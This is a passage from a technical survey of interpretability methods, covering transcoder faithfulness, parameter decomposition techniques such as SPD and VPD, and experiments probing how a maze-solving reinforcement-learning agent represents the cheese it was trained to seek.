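With $\alpha = 1$ and $b = 2$, this latent has the value 1 on $p$ and gives the correct output. This solution is also sparser than the true one, because it uses one latent instead of three. But the transcoder has memorised $p$, an input that the layer does not treat specially. If the first number in $p$ rises to 1.1, the latent raises all three outputs to 1.1, while the real layer would raise only the first.

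The difference shows up in the layer's Jacobian, which records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Penalising mismatches between the two Jacobians removed the special latent in this example. Olah describes the work as preliminary and expects superposition to prevent a perfect match in a real network.

The sparsity penalty can also favor shortcuts in CLTs. Suppose a network gets from "Dallas" to "Texas" in one layer and from "Texas" to "Austin" in a later one. A single CLT latent for "Dallas" could write "Texas" at the first layer and "Austin" at the later one, with no latent for the intermediate step. The penalty in *Circuit Tracing* depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of a latent's decoder vectors. If each decoder vector has length 1, two latents that accurately reproduce the two steps have a length of 1 each, but one latent that writes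 both vectors has a length of only $\sqrt2$, so the shortcut incurs a smaller penalty.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) reports this failure in a toy model with a known multi-step circuit. It also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes lead to very different explanations of the same behaviour. The Sacramento experiment supports the intermediate step in the Dallas case, but a network may have intermediate steps that are missing from its CLT graph.

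*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that judging a CLT by whether its outputs match the original model's is a purely behavioural test. This objection is fair for the 50 per cent figure, but Ameisen and colleagues also compared how the two models respond to interventions. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, so predictions about effects there are much less reliable.

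*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) presents the most serious challenge to transcoders so far. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched 13 open transcoders for latents whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely matched those of one neuron in the original MLP. In the late layers of Gemma models, these near-copies accounted for 58 per cent of latent activity in the smallest model and 83 per cent in the largest.

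The near-copies also seem to be the most faithful part of the dictionary. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The near-copies alone gave the same similarity, while the other latents alone gave about 0.05. Many of these other latents differed between training runs. In a dictionary of a million latents, only 22,000 reappeared when it was trained again with a different seed.

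Keeping only the most active neurons, and correcting their combined output with a trained linear map, also matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did. This weakens the usual argument against neurons, at least in late layers and for strong activations. Neurons were still much worse at representing specific two-word phrases. For 76 per cent of the phrases tested, the selected transcoder latent's strongest example contained the phrase, compared with almost none for neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested faithfulness only for very small changes in the input, so they haven't shown that the other latents are useless for interventions. But a candidate shard that matches no neuron and disappears in a second training run could easily be an artefact of the transcoder.

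### From single prompts to a general account

An attribution graph describes one prompt, but a claim about a shard covers many situations. Combining graphs is difficult because different latents are active on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. This is another case of splitting, which gets worse in larger dictionaries.

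The fixed weights between latents should in principle give a general account, but many large weights connect latents that are never active together, because millions of latents share the same space. These connections do nothing. Ameisen and colleagues filter them out by multiplying each weight by a measure of how strongly the two latents are active together. The filtering makes the remaining connections easier to interpret, but it also discards cases in which one latent reliably suppresses another, as competing shards might.

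The approach worked better on a narrow task. Among only the latents that were active on two-digit addition, most connections made sense. For example, latents for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 promoted answers ending in 5. A search for shards could similarly begin with a small set of situations, such as scenes with juice, though such scenes are harder to list completely than two-digit sums.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decompose the network's own weights instead of training a substitute, partly so that explanations of the network's behavior on single inputs can be combined into a general explanation.

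## Decomposing the weights

A transcoder is a substitute for part of a network and may not work the way the original does. Parameter decomposition instead splits the network's own weights into parts that add up to the original weights, so any combination of the parts is a set of weights the same network could have had. This suits a search for shards because reward shapes a network's computations by changing its weights.

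### Four aims

All of a network's weights can be written as one long list, $\theta$. A parameter component is another list of the same length, and the components should sum to $\theta$. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. They argue that a single direction in the space of all weights still implements the fact. Changing the weights along that direction changes the output on text that requires the fact, but removing that part of the weights should not affect the output on other text.

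Any list of numbers can be split in endless ways, so the methods need criteria for a good split. Bushnaq and colleagues use four:

- The components sum to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- On that input, one can remove the others in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
- Each component is simple, meaning that it contains as little computational machinery as possible.

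Without the last aim, the whole network could count as a single component. Treating each neuron as a component would give an exact sum but a needlessly long description. The third aim is close to the definition of a separable component, since removing a component should matter only where the network uses it.

Braun and colleagues also suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Cat plus car" would then be a feature only if the network had a mechanism dedicated to that mixture. This definition is less arbitrary than those in use, but it assumes there is a right way to divide the network into mechanisms.

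### A small matrix

The three features in a plane, with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, make a convenient example. A matrix that takes three inputs and stores them along those directions is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0.87 & -0.87 \end{pmatrix}$$

It splits into its columns:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.87 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & -0.87 \end{pmatrix}$$

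Each part has rank one, meaning it is a column vector times a row vector, $u v^{\mathsf T}$. Its output is $u$ scaled by how much of the input lies along $v$. If only the first input is on, the first part produces the correct output, $(1, 0)$. The other two produce zero, so removing or halving them changes nothing.

Splitting $W$ into its two rows also gives rank-one parts that sum to $W$. But if only the second input is on, the output is $(-0.5, 0.87)$, which requires both rows. When one input is on at a time, splitting by columns uses one part per input, while splitting by rows uses 1.67 on average. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to break a matrix into rank-one parts, can't find the columns because it returns at most two parts for a matrix with two rows.

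### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

Braun and colleagues' method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), starts with a set of components $P_c$, each as large as the network, and trains them with three losses. The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between $\theta$ and $\sum_c P_c$. For the minimality loss, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output on an input $x$. It then adds up the $k$ components with the largest contributions to get a smaller set of weights, $\kappa(x)$, and penalises the difference between the outputs:

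$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} = D\big(f(x \mid \theta),\, f(x \mid \kappa(x))\big)$$

The simplicity loss keeps the active components close to low rank:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}} = \sum_{c\ \text{active}}\ \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p, \qquad 0 < p < 1$$

The $\lambda$s are the singular values of the component's matrix in layer $l$. A component that reads and writes only a few directions has few nonzero singular values and so a low penalty.

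Braun and colleagues tested APD on a toy network that stores five features in two dimensions. The components pointed almost the same way as the columns of the weight matrix, with an average cosine of 0.998, but were about 11 per cent too short, much like the shrinkage in SAEs. In a harder test, a network with 50 neurons had to compute 100 functions, so several functions had to share each neuron. APD still found a component for each function. Removing half the components raised the error only slightly if those for the active inputs remained, but a lot if they were removed. However, some components also carried part of a second function, and removing one of these damaged both functions.

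APD is impractical for much larger networks. Each component takes as much memory as the network itself, so the memory required could in the worst case grow with the square of the number of weights. The results also depend heavily on $k$, which nobody would know in advance for a real network. In addition, gradients often poorly predict the effect of removing a component.

### Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

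Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the full-sized components with rank-one subcomponents, each confined to a single weight matrix:

$$W^l \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c^l\,(V_c^l)^{\mathsf T}$$

This saves a lot of memory, because a 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, while a rank-one subcomponent of it needs only 3,840 numbers. The number of subcomponents, $C$, can exceed the number of rows or columns, so the method can separate computations in superposition.

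Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) also drops $k$ and the gradient estimates. A small trained network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance, $g_c(x)$, a number from 0 to 1 for how far the subcomponent resists removal on input $x$. SPD then removes subcomponents by random amounts, within limits that the importances set:

$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\, r_c, \qquad r_c \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1), \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^{\mathsf T}$$

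A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. At 0, it can end up anywhere between absent and fully present, and at 0.95 it can lose up to 5 per cent of its strength. Two losses pull the importances in opposite directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} = D\big(f(x \mid W'),\, f(x \mid W)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} = \sum_{l,c} |g_c^l(x)|^p$$

The importance loss pushes every $g_c$ towards 0. The reconstruction loss pushes $g_c$ back up if removing the subcomponent changes the output. In the matrix example with only the first input on, the importances should settle at 1, 0 and 0.

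SPD recovered the columns of the toy networks with almost no shrinkage because it penalises importances rather than the size of the weights. The recovered columns were within about 3 per cent of their true lengths.

### Why removal in any combination discourages splitting

SAEs and transcoders tend to split one feature among more latents as the dictionary grows, and a decomposition of weights can split parts in the same way. Suppose a layer copies its two-dimensional input, so its matrix is the identity $I$, and the input is always one of the three directions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ above. Two rank-one parts, one for each axis, describe the layer correctly, and most inputs need both.

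A cheating decomposition could use $d_1 d_1^{\mathsf T}$, $d_2 d_2^{\mathsf T}$ and $d_3 d_3^{\mathsf T}$ as specialised parts, one for each input. On $d_1$, the part $d_1 d_1^{\mathsf T}$ returns exactly $d_1$, so every input needs only one part. These parts sum to $1.5\,I$ instead of the required $I$, but adding a leftover matrix of $-0.5\,I$ corrects the sum. If the leftover is marked unimportant on every input, each input still needs only one part. The required sum is therefore not enough to prevent splitting, although Braun and colleagues had argued that it would be. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a similar counterexample that also uses a leftover matrix.

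The cheat fails when parts can be removed in any combination. On $d_1$, the parts for $d_2$ and $d_3$ and the leftover are all supposedly irrelevant, so switching them on or off shouldn't change the output. But with the correct part on, adding only the leftover gives $0.5\,d_1$, adding the parts for $d_2$ and $d_3$ without the leftover gives $1.5\,d_1$, and adding only the part for $d_2$ also makes the output point in the wrong direction. The reconstruction loss therefore forces the importances of these parts up, which removes the cheat's advantage.

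The SPD experiments included a test like this, a toy network with a two-dimensional identity matrix in the middle. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for that matrix and used two. APD failed to find the correct parts of this network.

The results were less clear for the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. SPD and APD both found one part per function in the input matrix, but their results differed for the output matrix. APD split it into about 100 parts, while SPD found 50 subcomponents that are always active together, in effect one large component. The SPD paper attributes the difference to APD's choice of $k$, which is plausible. But SPD also split the matrix into roughly one part per function when the importance penalty was too strong, and the right answer was not known for sure in advance, so this test is weaker evidence than one with a known answer. Results on networks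 that spread each function over two or three layers also varied with the random seed.

### Two facts in GPT-2

Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to text in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. The original importance function scores each position separately, so it could give both uses of "bank" in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager" the same score, even if only one of them matters for the next word. They added a small attention layer so that importance could depend on the rest of the sentence.

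They then decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. The model needed 96 subcomponents for both. Suppressing one that was active only on "Woods" made "golf" much less likely and had little effect on other facts. For Bryant, they had to suppress one subcomponent on part of the first name and another on the surname. The model still answered "Tiger Woods" when prompted for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit removed the link from athlete to sport but not the link from sport to athlete.

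These look like small separable components. But a decomposition fitted to two sentences leaves most of the network unexplained, and training can use the unexplained parts to build new circuits that the original doesn't have. Christensen and Smith added losses to discourage this. The suppression experiments are the better evidence, because they changed the original model's weights.

### Searching for the worst removals

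Random removals can miss serious faults. Suppose the output breaks only when 20 particular subcomponents are all at less than a tenth of their strength. If all 20 have an importance of 0, random sampling would hit this combination about once in $10^{20}$ tries. adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), the method that Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in 2026, searches for such combinations by gradient ascent and adds the worst one it finds to the loss:

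$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \max_{r}\ \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} D\big(f(x_b \mid W),\, f(x_b \mid W'(r))\big)$$

When they trained without this loss, the search could find removals that made the model's predictions worse than random, even though, according to the importances, the removed parts didn't matter.

Requiring that no removal ever change the output would be too strict, however. Suppose 100 unused circuits each add a little noise to the output, half of them $+0.01$ and half $-0.01$. The noise normally cancels, but a search that removed only the negative half would shift the output by 0.5. To find systematic faults instead, Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition by applying the same pattern of removals to every text in a batch. In training, they keep one set of removals from batch to batch and adjust it a few times at each step.

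VPD also adds a stronger test of simplicity. Two unrelated circuits that write to the same direction can merge into a single rank-one matrix, because $u v_A^{\mathsf T} + u v_B^{\mathsf T} = u\,(v_A + v_B)^{\mathsf T}$. The importance loss doesn't discourage this, so VPD penalises subcomponents that are important often:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l,c} s_c^l \log_2\big(1 + s_c^l\big), \qquad s_c^l = \sum_{\text{tokens}} |g_c^l|^p$$

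Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch. A merged subcomponent that is fully important on 8 tokens contributes $8\log_2 9 \approx 25.4$ to the sum. Two separate subcomponents that are each fully important on 4 tokens together contribute $2 \times 4\log_2 5 \approx 18.6$, so the loss favours keeping them separate. VPD's full loss combines these two terms with SPD's reconstruction and importance losses and a penalty on $\Delta$, the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents.

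### A four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They left out the embeddings, which hold more than half of the parameters, and decomposed the other 24 matrices. About 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents were in use at the end of training. On an average token, 205 of those in use, or about 2 per cent, had an importance above zero.

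The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents in place. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that the model had used when it first reached the same loss. Every row except the first leaves out $\Delta$.

| Weights in use | Prediction loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
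| Random removals | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The model keeps most of its ability to predict text when it runs on 2 per cent of its subcomponents, but its loss is that of a much less trained model. The 12 per cent is close to the 10 per cent that Gao and colleagues reported for an SAE in one layer of GPT-4. VPD reached 12 per cent while replacing weights in every layer, though the two models are too different for a fair comparison.

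The adversarial results are worse. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is 0 when the two are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, 3.8 after 80 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Guessing all 50,277 tokens with equal probability would give at most 10.8. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts are therefore essential to the model. It is unclear how much this matters, because someone editing the model would be unlikely to choose such a combination by accident.

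### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on this model and used them to replace all four MLPs. At the same sparsity, VPD damaged the model's predictions less than transcoders trained in the usual way, to match the MLPs' outputs. This held for three ways of counting active parts.

VPD has an advantage in this test, however, because it trains on the model's final predictions. When the transcoders were also trained on the final predictions, the best of them raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But these transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. Some were trained with each layer receiving the original model's activations. When they instead received activations that included the errors of earlier transcoders, they raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 under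 all the conditions tested. This is good evidence that the transcoders had learned to compensate for particular errors and that VPD had not.

Once very low importances were filtered out, the subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the latents of ordinary transcoders. They also showed little sign of splitting. As the number available increased from half the usual amount to four times it, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a stricter count than the 10,000 above), while the number of working transcoder latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

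A second test for splitting is less convincing. Bushnaq and colleagues counted how many parts of a small decomposition had more than one close match in a larger one, and found 57 per cent for per-layer transcoders and 2.7 per cent for VPD. But VPD's subcomponents often have no close match at all in another run. Across random seeds, the average cosine between a subcomponent's write direction and its nearest counterpart was 0.48, and a match required more than 0.5. For whole rank-one matrices, the average was 0.28. Ordinary per-layer transcoders averaged 0.81. By the standard that applies to SAE latents, many VPD subcomponents are not yet reliable units of the network.

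### Computations spread over attention heads

Attribution graphs built from transcoders take attention patterns as given, but VPD decomposes the matrices that produce them. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the query. Researchers usually study one head at a time, but most VPD subcomponents span all the heads in a layer.

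In the model's second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent are important on more than 96 per cent of tokens. Together they direct attention to the most recent tokens in several heads. The effect is strongest in one head, where on average about 60 per cent of attention goes to the previous token. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all of these heads, while no other query subcomponent in the layer had a noticeable effect. Ablating only the main head would have removed part of this behaviour, along with whatever else that head does.

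Another query subcomponent responds to most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but usually has causal importance only after words like "it" or "there", as in "there is". It works with key subcomponents that respond to those earlier words, and without them the query has nothing to match. Recording when it responds would therefore misrepresent when it affects the output. Causal importance is the better measure for shards, which are supposed to steer behaviour only in certain situations.

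### Six subcomponents or 150

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction. Six were enough, and they raised the probability to 0.895. Some of the six carry the information that a princess is female forward to "lost", and the others detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The same six also worked for "The lady lost her crown".

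These six subcomponents are only part of the mechanism. They can produce the answer, but they can't suppress the pathways that would produce other answers. When the adversarial search could switch the remaining subcomponents partly on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 subcomponents mostly survived the search and kept the probability at 0.443.

A second example, in which the model has to close an angle bracket, supports this. Removing one layer's attention output lowered the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. In the pruned model, the same ablation visibly lowered the probability, to 0.021, only when the search was also running, so simple pruning had hidden the layer's importance.

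Researchers who looked for a shard by finding the smallest set of parts that produces a behaviour could make the same mistake. They would probably find the parts that promote seeking the juice and miss those that suppress the alternatives.

### Grouping subcomponents

Each subcomponent belongs to one matrix, so a mechanism that spans several layers will appear as several subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues group those that tend to be important on the same tokens. They look for the grouping that gives the shortest description of what the model uses, with the cost

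$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,\big(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\big)$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ the number of tokens on which any member of group $i$ is important, and $r_i$ the number of rank-one parts in the group. Naming one of $k$ groups takes $\log_2 k$ bits, so merging parts that work together saves on names. But the merged group then counts as active even when only one of its members is needed, and $\alpha$ sets the price of that.

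The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in a group of its own and merges pairs, usually choosing among the cheapest merges, until merging no longer lowers the cost. Take two subcomponents that are important equally often, and let $q$ be the probability that one is important when the other is. Merging them pays if

$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}$$

With 10,000 groups, the limit is about 60 for $q = 0.9$ and 6.6 for $q = 0.5$. The choice of $\alpha$ therefore determines how large the components are, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune $\alpha$ carefully.

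One of the resulting components responds to opening angle brackets and has parts in two layers. Most of the analysis used single subcomponents, though, because these were usually clear enough by themselves. The method compares importances only at the same token, so it would miss a mechanism whose query and key act at different tokens. Any tendency that links an earlier cue to a later action would be hard to group correctly.

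### Editing by hand

A rank-one subcomponent suggests a simple edit: keep the direction it reads and change the direction it writes. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third layer that are active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and much less active on the same characters elsewhere. They picked one and replaced its write vector $U$, so that it strongly promoted the letter "o":

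$$W' = W - \left(U + \alpha\, \frac{u_o}{\lVert u_o \rVert}\right) V^{\mathsf T}$$

The vector $u_o$ is the direction that raises the probability of "o", and $\alpha$ here sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because this subcomponent's reading, $V^{\mathsf T}x$, is negative on emoticons. The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, like ":o".

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the hand edit with LoRA finetuning. A LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed the rest of the data more. A LoRA trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the hand edit did. They acknowledge that they chose the task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents just for emoticons. The edit shows that a person can use a subcomponent to make a predictable change without training.

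### Directions in the gradients

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, decompose how the output responds to small changes in the weights. For each input $x_i$, their method, L3D, takes the network's output on another, randomly chosen input as a reference $y_r$. It then computes how changing each weight would move the output towards or away from the reference:

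$$\gamma_i = \nabla_W\, D\big(f(x_i, W),\, y_r\big)$$

This gradient is as long as the list of weights. L3D learns a set of directions such that a few of them can rebuild the gradient for any input, much as an SAE rebuilds activations:

$$\hat\gamma_i = V^{\text{out}}\, \mathrm{TopK}\big(V^{\text{in}} \gamma_i\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \frac{\lVert \gamma - \hat\gamma \rVert_2}{\lVert \gamma \rVert_2}$$

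In the loss, $\gamma$ stands for a batch of gradients. Each column of $V^{\text{out}}$ is a candidate circuit. L3D restricts these circuits to low rank to save memory. To test a circuit $v$, one shifts the weights to $W + \delta v$ and checks which outputs change.

On a toy network with five features in two dimensions, L3D found one circuit per feature, with a reconstruction error of 19 per cent. Shifting the weights along one circuit mainly changed the output for its own feature, and a large enough shift switched that feature off. Chrisman and colleagues also report recovering circuits almost perfectly in harder toy networks, including some whose circuits share weights, and they give preliminary results on a real transformer and an image model.

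L3D's directions don't have to sum to the original weights, so they don't fully describe the network. A gradient also describes only very small changes. A ReLU neuron just below its threshold has a gradient of zero, even though a slightly larger change would turn it on. Chrisman and colleagues note that switching a computation off is less straightforward in networks where the effect of a change varies with its size. SPD and VPD avoid this problem by actually removing the parts, but this takes much more compute.

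### Cost, size and whether there are mechanisms to find

VPD takes a lot of compute for the size of the model. The network that predicts causal importance is a transformer whose published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to decompose. Training ran over about 13 billion tokens, with several extra passes at each step for the adversarial search. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that decomposing only the parts that matter for a chosen set of texts might take less compute. This would suit a search for shards that starts from particular situations. They also suggest applying VPD to the difference between a model's weights before and after finetuning.

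The method also needs tuning, and most of the work usually goes into the weight on the importance loss and the two learning rates, one for the decomposition and one for the adversarial search. If the importance loss is too strong, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs badly. If it is too weak, too many subcomponents are active at once. Researchers can compare the result with a likely answer on a toy network, but they have no such answer for a language model.

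A model that closes brackets and picks pronouns is also unlikely to contain shards. Nobody knows whether the method would still work on a model large enough to pursue goals, or whether such a model has parts of this kind. Parameter decomposition assumes that a network uses different mechanisms on different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that if this were false, no method could split the network into separable parts. Their results partly support the assumption: 2 per cent of the subcomponents account for most of the computation on a typical token, but some combinations of the rest can't be removed.

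The poor agreement between seeds might persist even with perfect training. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions instead of one correct set of mechanisms, in which case two different decompositions of the same weights could both be correct.

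## What has been found in networks with several goals or traits

The most direct search for shards so far was a 2023 study of a small network that moves a mouse through mazes. The network suits the question because it was trained by reinforcement learning and behaves as if it had more than one goal. Alex Turner, who had proposed shard theory with Pope the year before, mentored the team. The team wrote down its predictions before gathering data, then examined and edited the network's own units rather than using a sparse dictionary.

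### The mouse, the cheese and the corner

The network, which moves a mouse through a maze, has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, and each filter outputs a grid, called a channel, that roughly keeps the layout of the picture. At every step the network receives an image of the whole maze and chooses a move. During training, the mouse was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right instead. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the network is still competent but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

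Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, first tested whether the situation determines which goal the mouse pursues. They took about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split, and tried to predict the mouse's choice from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the walking and straight-line distances from the decision square to the cheese. The predictions were right 82.4 per cent of the time on held-out mazes. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time, so using the three distances removed a little over a third of the errors.

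The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese helps predict the mouse's choice even after allowing for walking distance. That's odd if the network only learned to reach rewards quickly, since walls can block the straight path. It fits shard theory better, because visible closeness to the cheese is a cue that could trigger a learned tendency. The team's earlier blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), describes one maze where the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese and another where it won't go two squares out of its way. The cheese it ignores is farther from the corner where cheese was always placed in training.

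All this concerns behaviour. It makes context-dependent goals plausible, but a single computation that weighs up all the distances could produce the same choices.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activation consists of 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers. Mini and colleagues looked through these channels and found 11 that track the cheese's location. In channel 55, for example, the positive values are where the cheese is and move when it moves.

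To test whether the network uses this information, they patched the 11 channels with values from a different maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The second figure should have been zero if the channels carried only the cheese's position, so they must carry other information too.

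The blog post adds a control with 11 other channels from the same layer. It measures the average change in the probabilities of all moves across 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a different place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position matters only for the channels that track it, as expected. But most of the change appears even when the cheese hasn't moved, and Turner found the numbers a bit weaker than he would have expected. Averaging over every square probably dilutes the effect, because on most squares the mouse has no real decision to make.

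The team could also direct the mouse. Setting one number in channel 55 to a large positive value, out of 32,768 numbers in the layer, often drew the mouse to the matching part of the maze. Mini and colleagues scored these edits by the probability of each move on the direct path to the target, averaged geometrically so that long paths don't automatically score lower:

$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t\right)^{1/n}$$

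In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. This difference compounds over a path, so a rise of that size at each of 20 steps would make the direct route about four times as likely.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network also has cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the 11 channels. Another possible reason is that a value set by hand poorly imitates the pattern real cheese produces. Either way, the 11 channels don't account for the whole tendency to seek cheese, so deleting them would not fully test how the network behaves without it.

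An ablation in the blog post comes closest to testing separability. Zeroing channel 55 in dozens of mazes slightly but reliably weakened the pull of the cheese, and the team saw no other effect. This is the result one would hope for from a separable component, but the team judged it by eye, and zeroing one of 11 overlapping channels can be expected to have only a slight effect.

### A belief about the cheese or a drive to reach it

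A commenter on the blog post questioned whether channel 55 is part of the mouse's motivation, since it might only encode where the cheese is. Moving the channel's peak would then redirect the mouse by changing its information about the cheese's location, without changing its goal.

Some of the team's results support this reading. They computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese in the same maze, and subtracted it at every step. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the top right. Adding random numbers of similar size made it wander incoherently, so the subtraction did more than disrupt the network. Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was in roughly the same place. Both results make sense if the subtraction hides the cheese at one spot, since adding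 the vector would only repeat information the network already has. But the edited mouse sometimes behaved differently from a mouse in a maze with no cheese.

The replies under the post use "motivation" as shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a place that moves with the cheese, so a signal for the cheese's position counts as part of it. They also note that the channels are not interchangeable. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affects only some parts of the maze. This suggests that the channels feed computations that encourage the pursuit of cheese under slightly different conditions. The commenter answered that editing beliefs would not give reliable control over a more capable agent, whose plans depend on many other things.

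The objection seems right about the channels, even if the team's definition of motivation is reasonable. When Mini and colleagues copied in activations from a maze where the cheese was far from the corner, the mouse ignored the copied cheese location, much as it often ignores real cheese in such places. The channels encoded a position, and a later part of the network determined whether the mouse acted on it. That later part would be the context-triggered component that shard theory predicts, but these experiments didn't isolate it.

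### How far the cheese's influence reaches

A 2024 follow-up looked for that step by placing the same mouse in mazes without walls. Adding cheese changed the mouse's preferred direction sharply on squares near the cheese and hardly at all on distant ones. The author expected the network's internal state to show the same pattern, with later layers no longer representing cheese that was too far away to have much effect on the mouse's direction.

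That prediction failed. Probes could detect whether there was cheese in the maze from nearly every layer, wherever the mouse was, and their accuracy fell only to about 90 per cent at the final output. From the layer that contains channel 55 onwards, a probe often needed only a single number. But the size of the difference that cheese made to the later layers did depend on distance. It was largest in a layer near the output when the mouse stood next to the cheese, and had mostly faded once the mouse was about four squares away along the diagonal.

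A latent for cheese in this network would be active in every maze that contains cheese, so someone searching with a dictionary could mistake it for a detector whose role doesn't depend on context. The context affects how strongly later layers respond. The experiment is limited because the network was never trained on an empty maze and nobody intervened on the layers that responded to distance.

Another follow-up suggests that the two goals share parts by the end of the network. In the last convolutional layer, one channel acts as a signal to go up. In mazes like those used in training, high activity in this channel almost always meant that the path to the cheese led upwards. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still followed this signal about 95 per cent of the time and usually missed the cheese. Zeroing the channel in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner raised the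 share in which the mouse found it from 40 to 52 per cent. In 3.5 per cent of the mazes, though, the mouse found the cheese only with the channel intact. A channel that represents a direction contributes to whichever goal lies that way, so deleting it can't remove one goal without affecting the other.

### An agent that collects keys in order

A network with more than two targets may not have separate channels for each one. A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, posted in 2026, studied an agent that must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opening a lock with each, before it can reach a gem. The agent's network has five convolutional layers and was also trained by reinforcement learning. Even in a maze without locks, where the agent could go straight to anything, it went for the blue key first about 93 per cent of the time.

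The experimenters put each of the four objects in turn at the end of the same corridor and recorded the network along an identical walk. The same channels were active for all four objects, at different average levels, rather than one set for the blue key and another for the green. These levels rose and fell almost in parallel during the walk, with average correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 in two of the layers.

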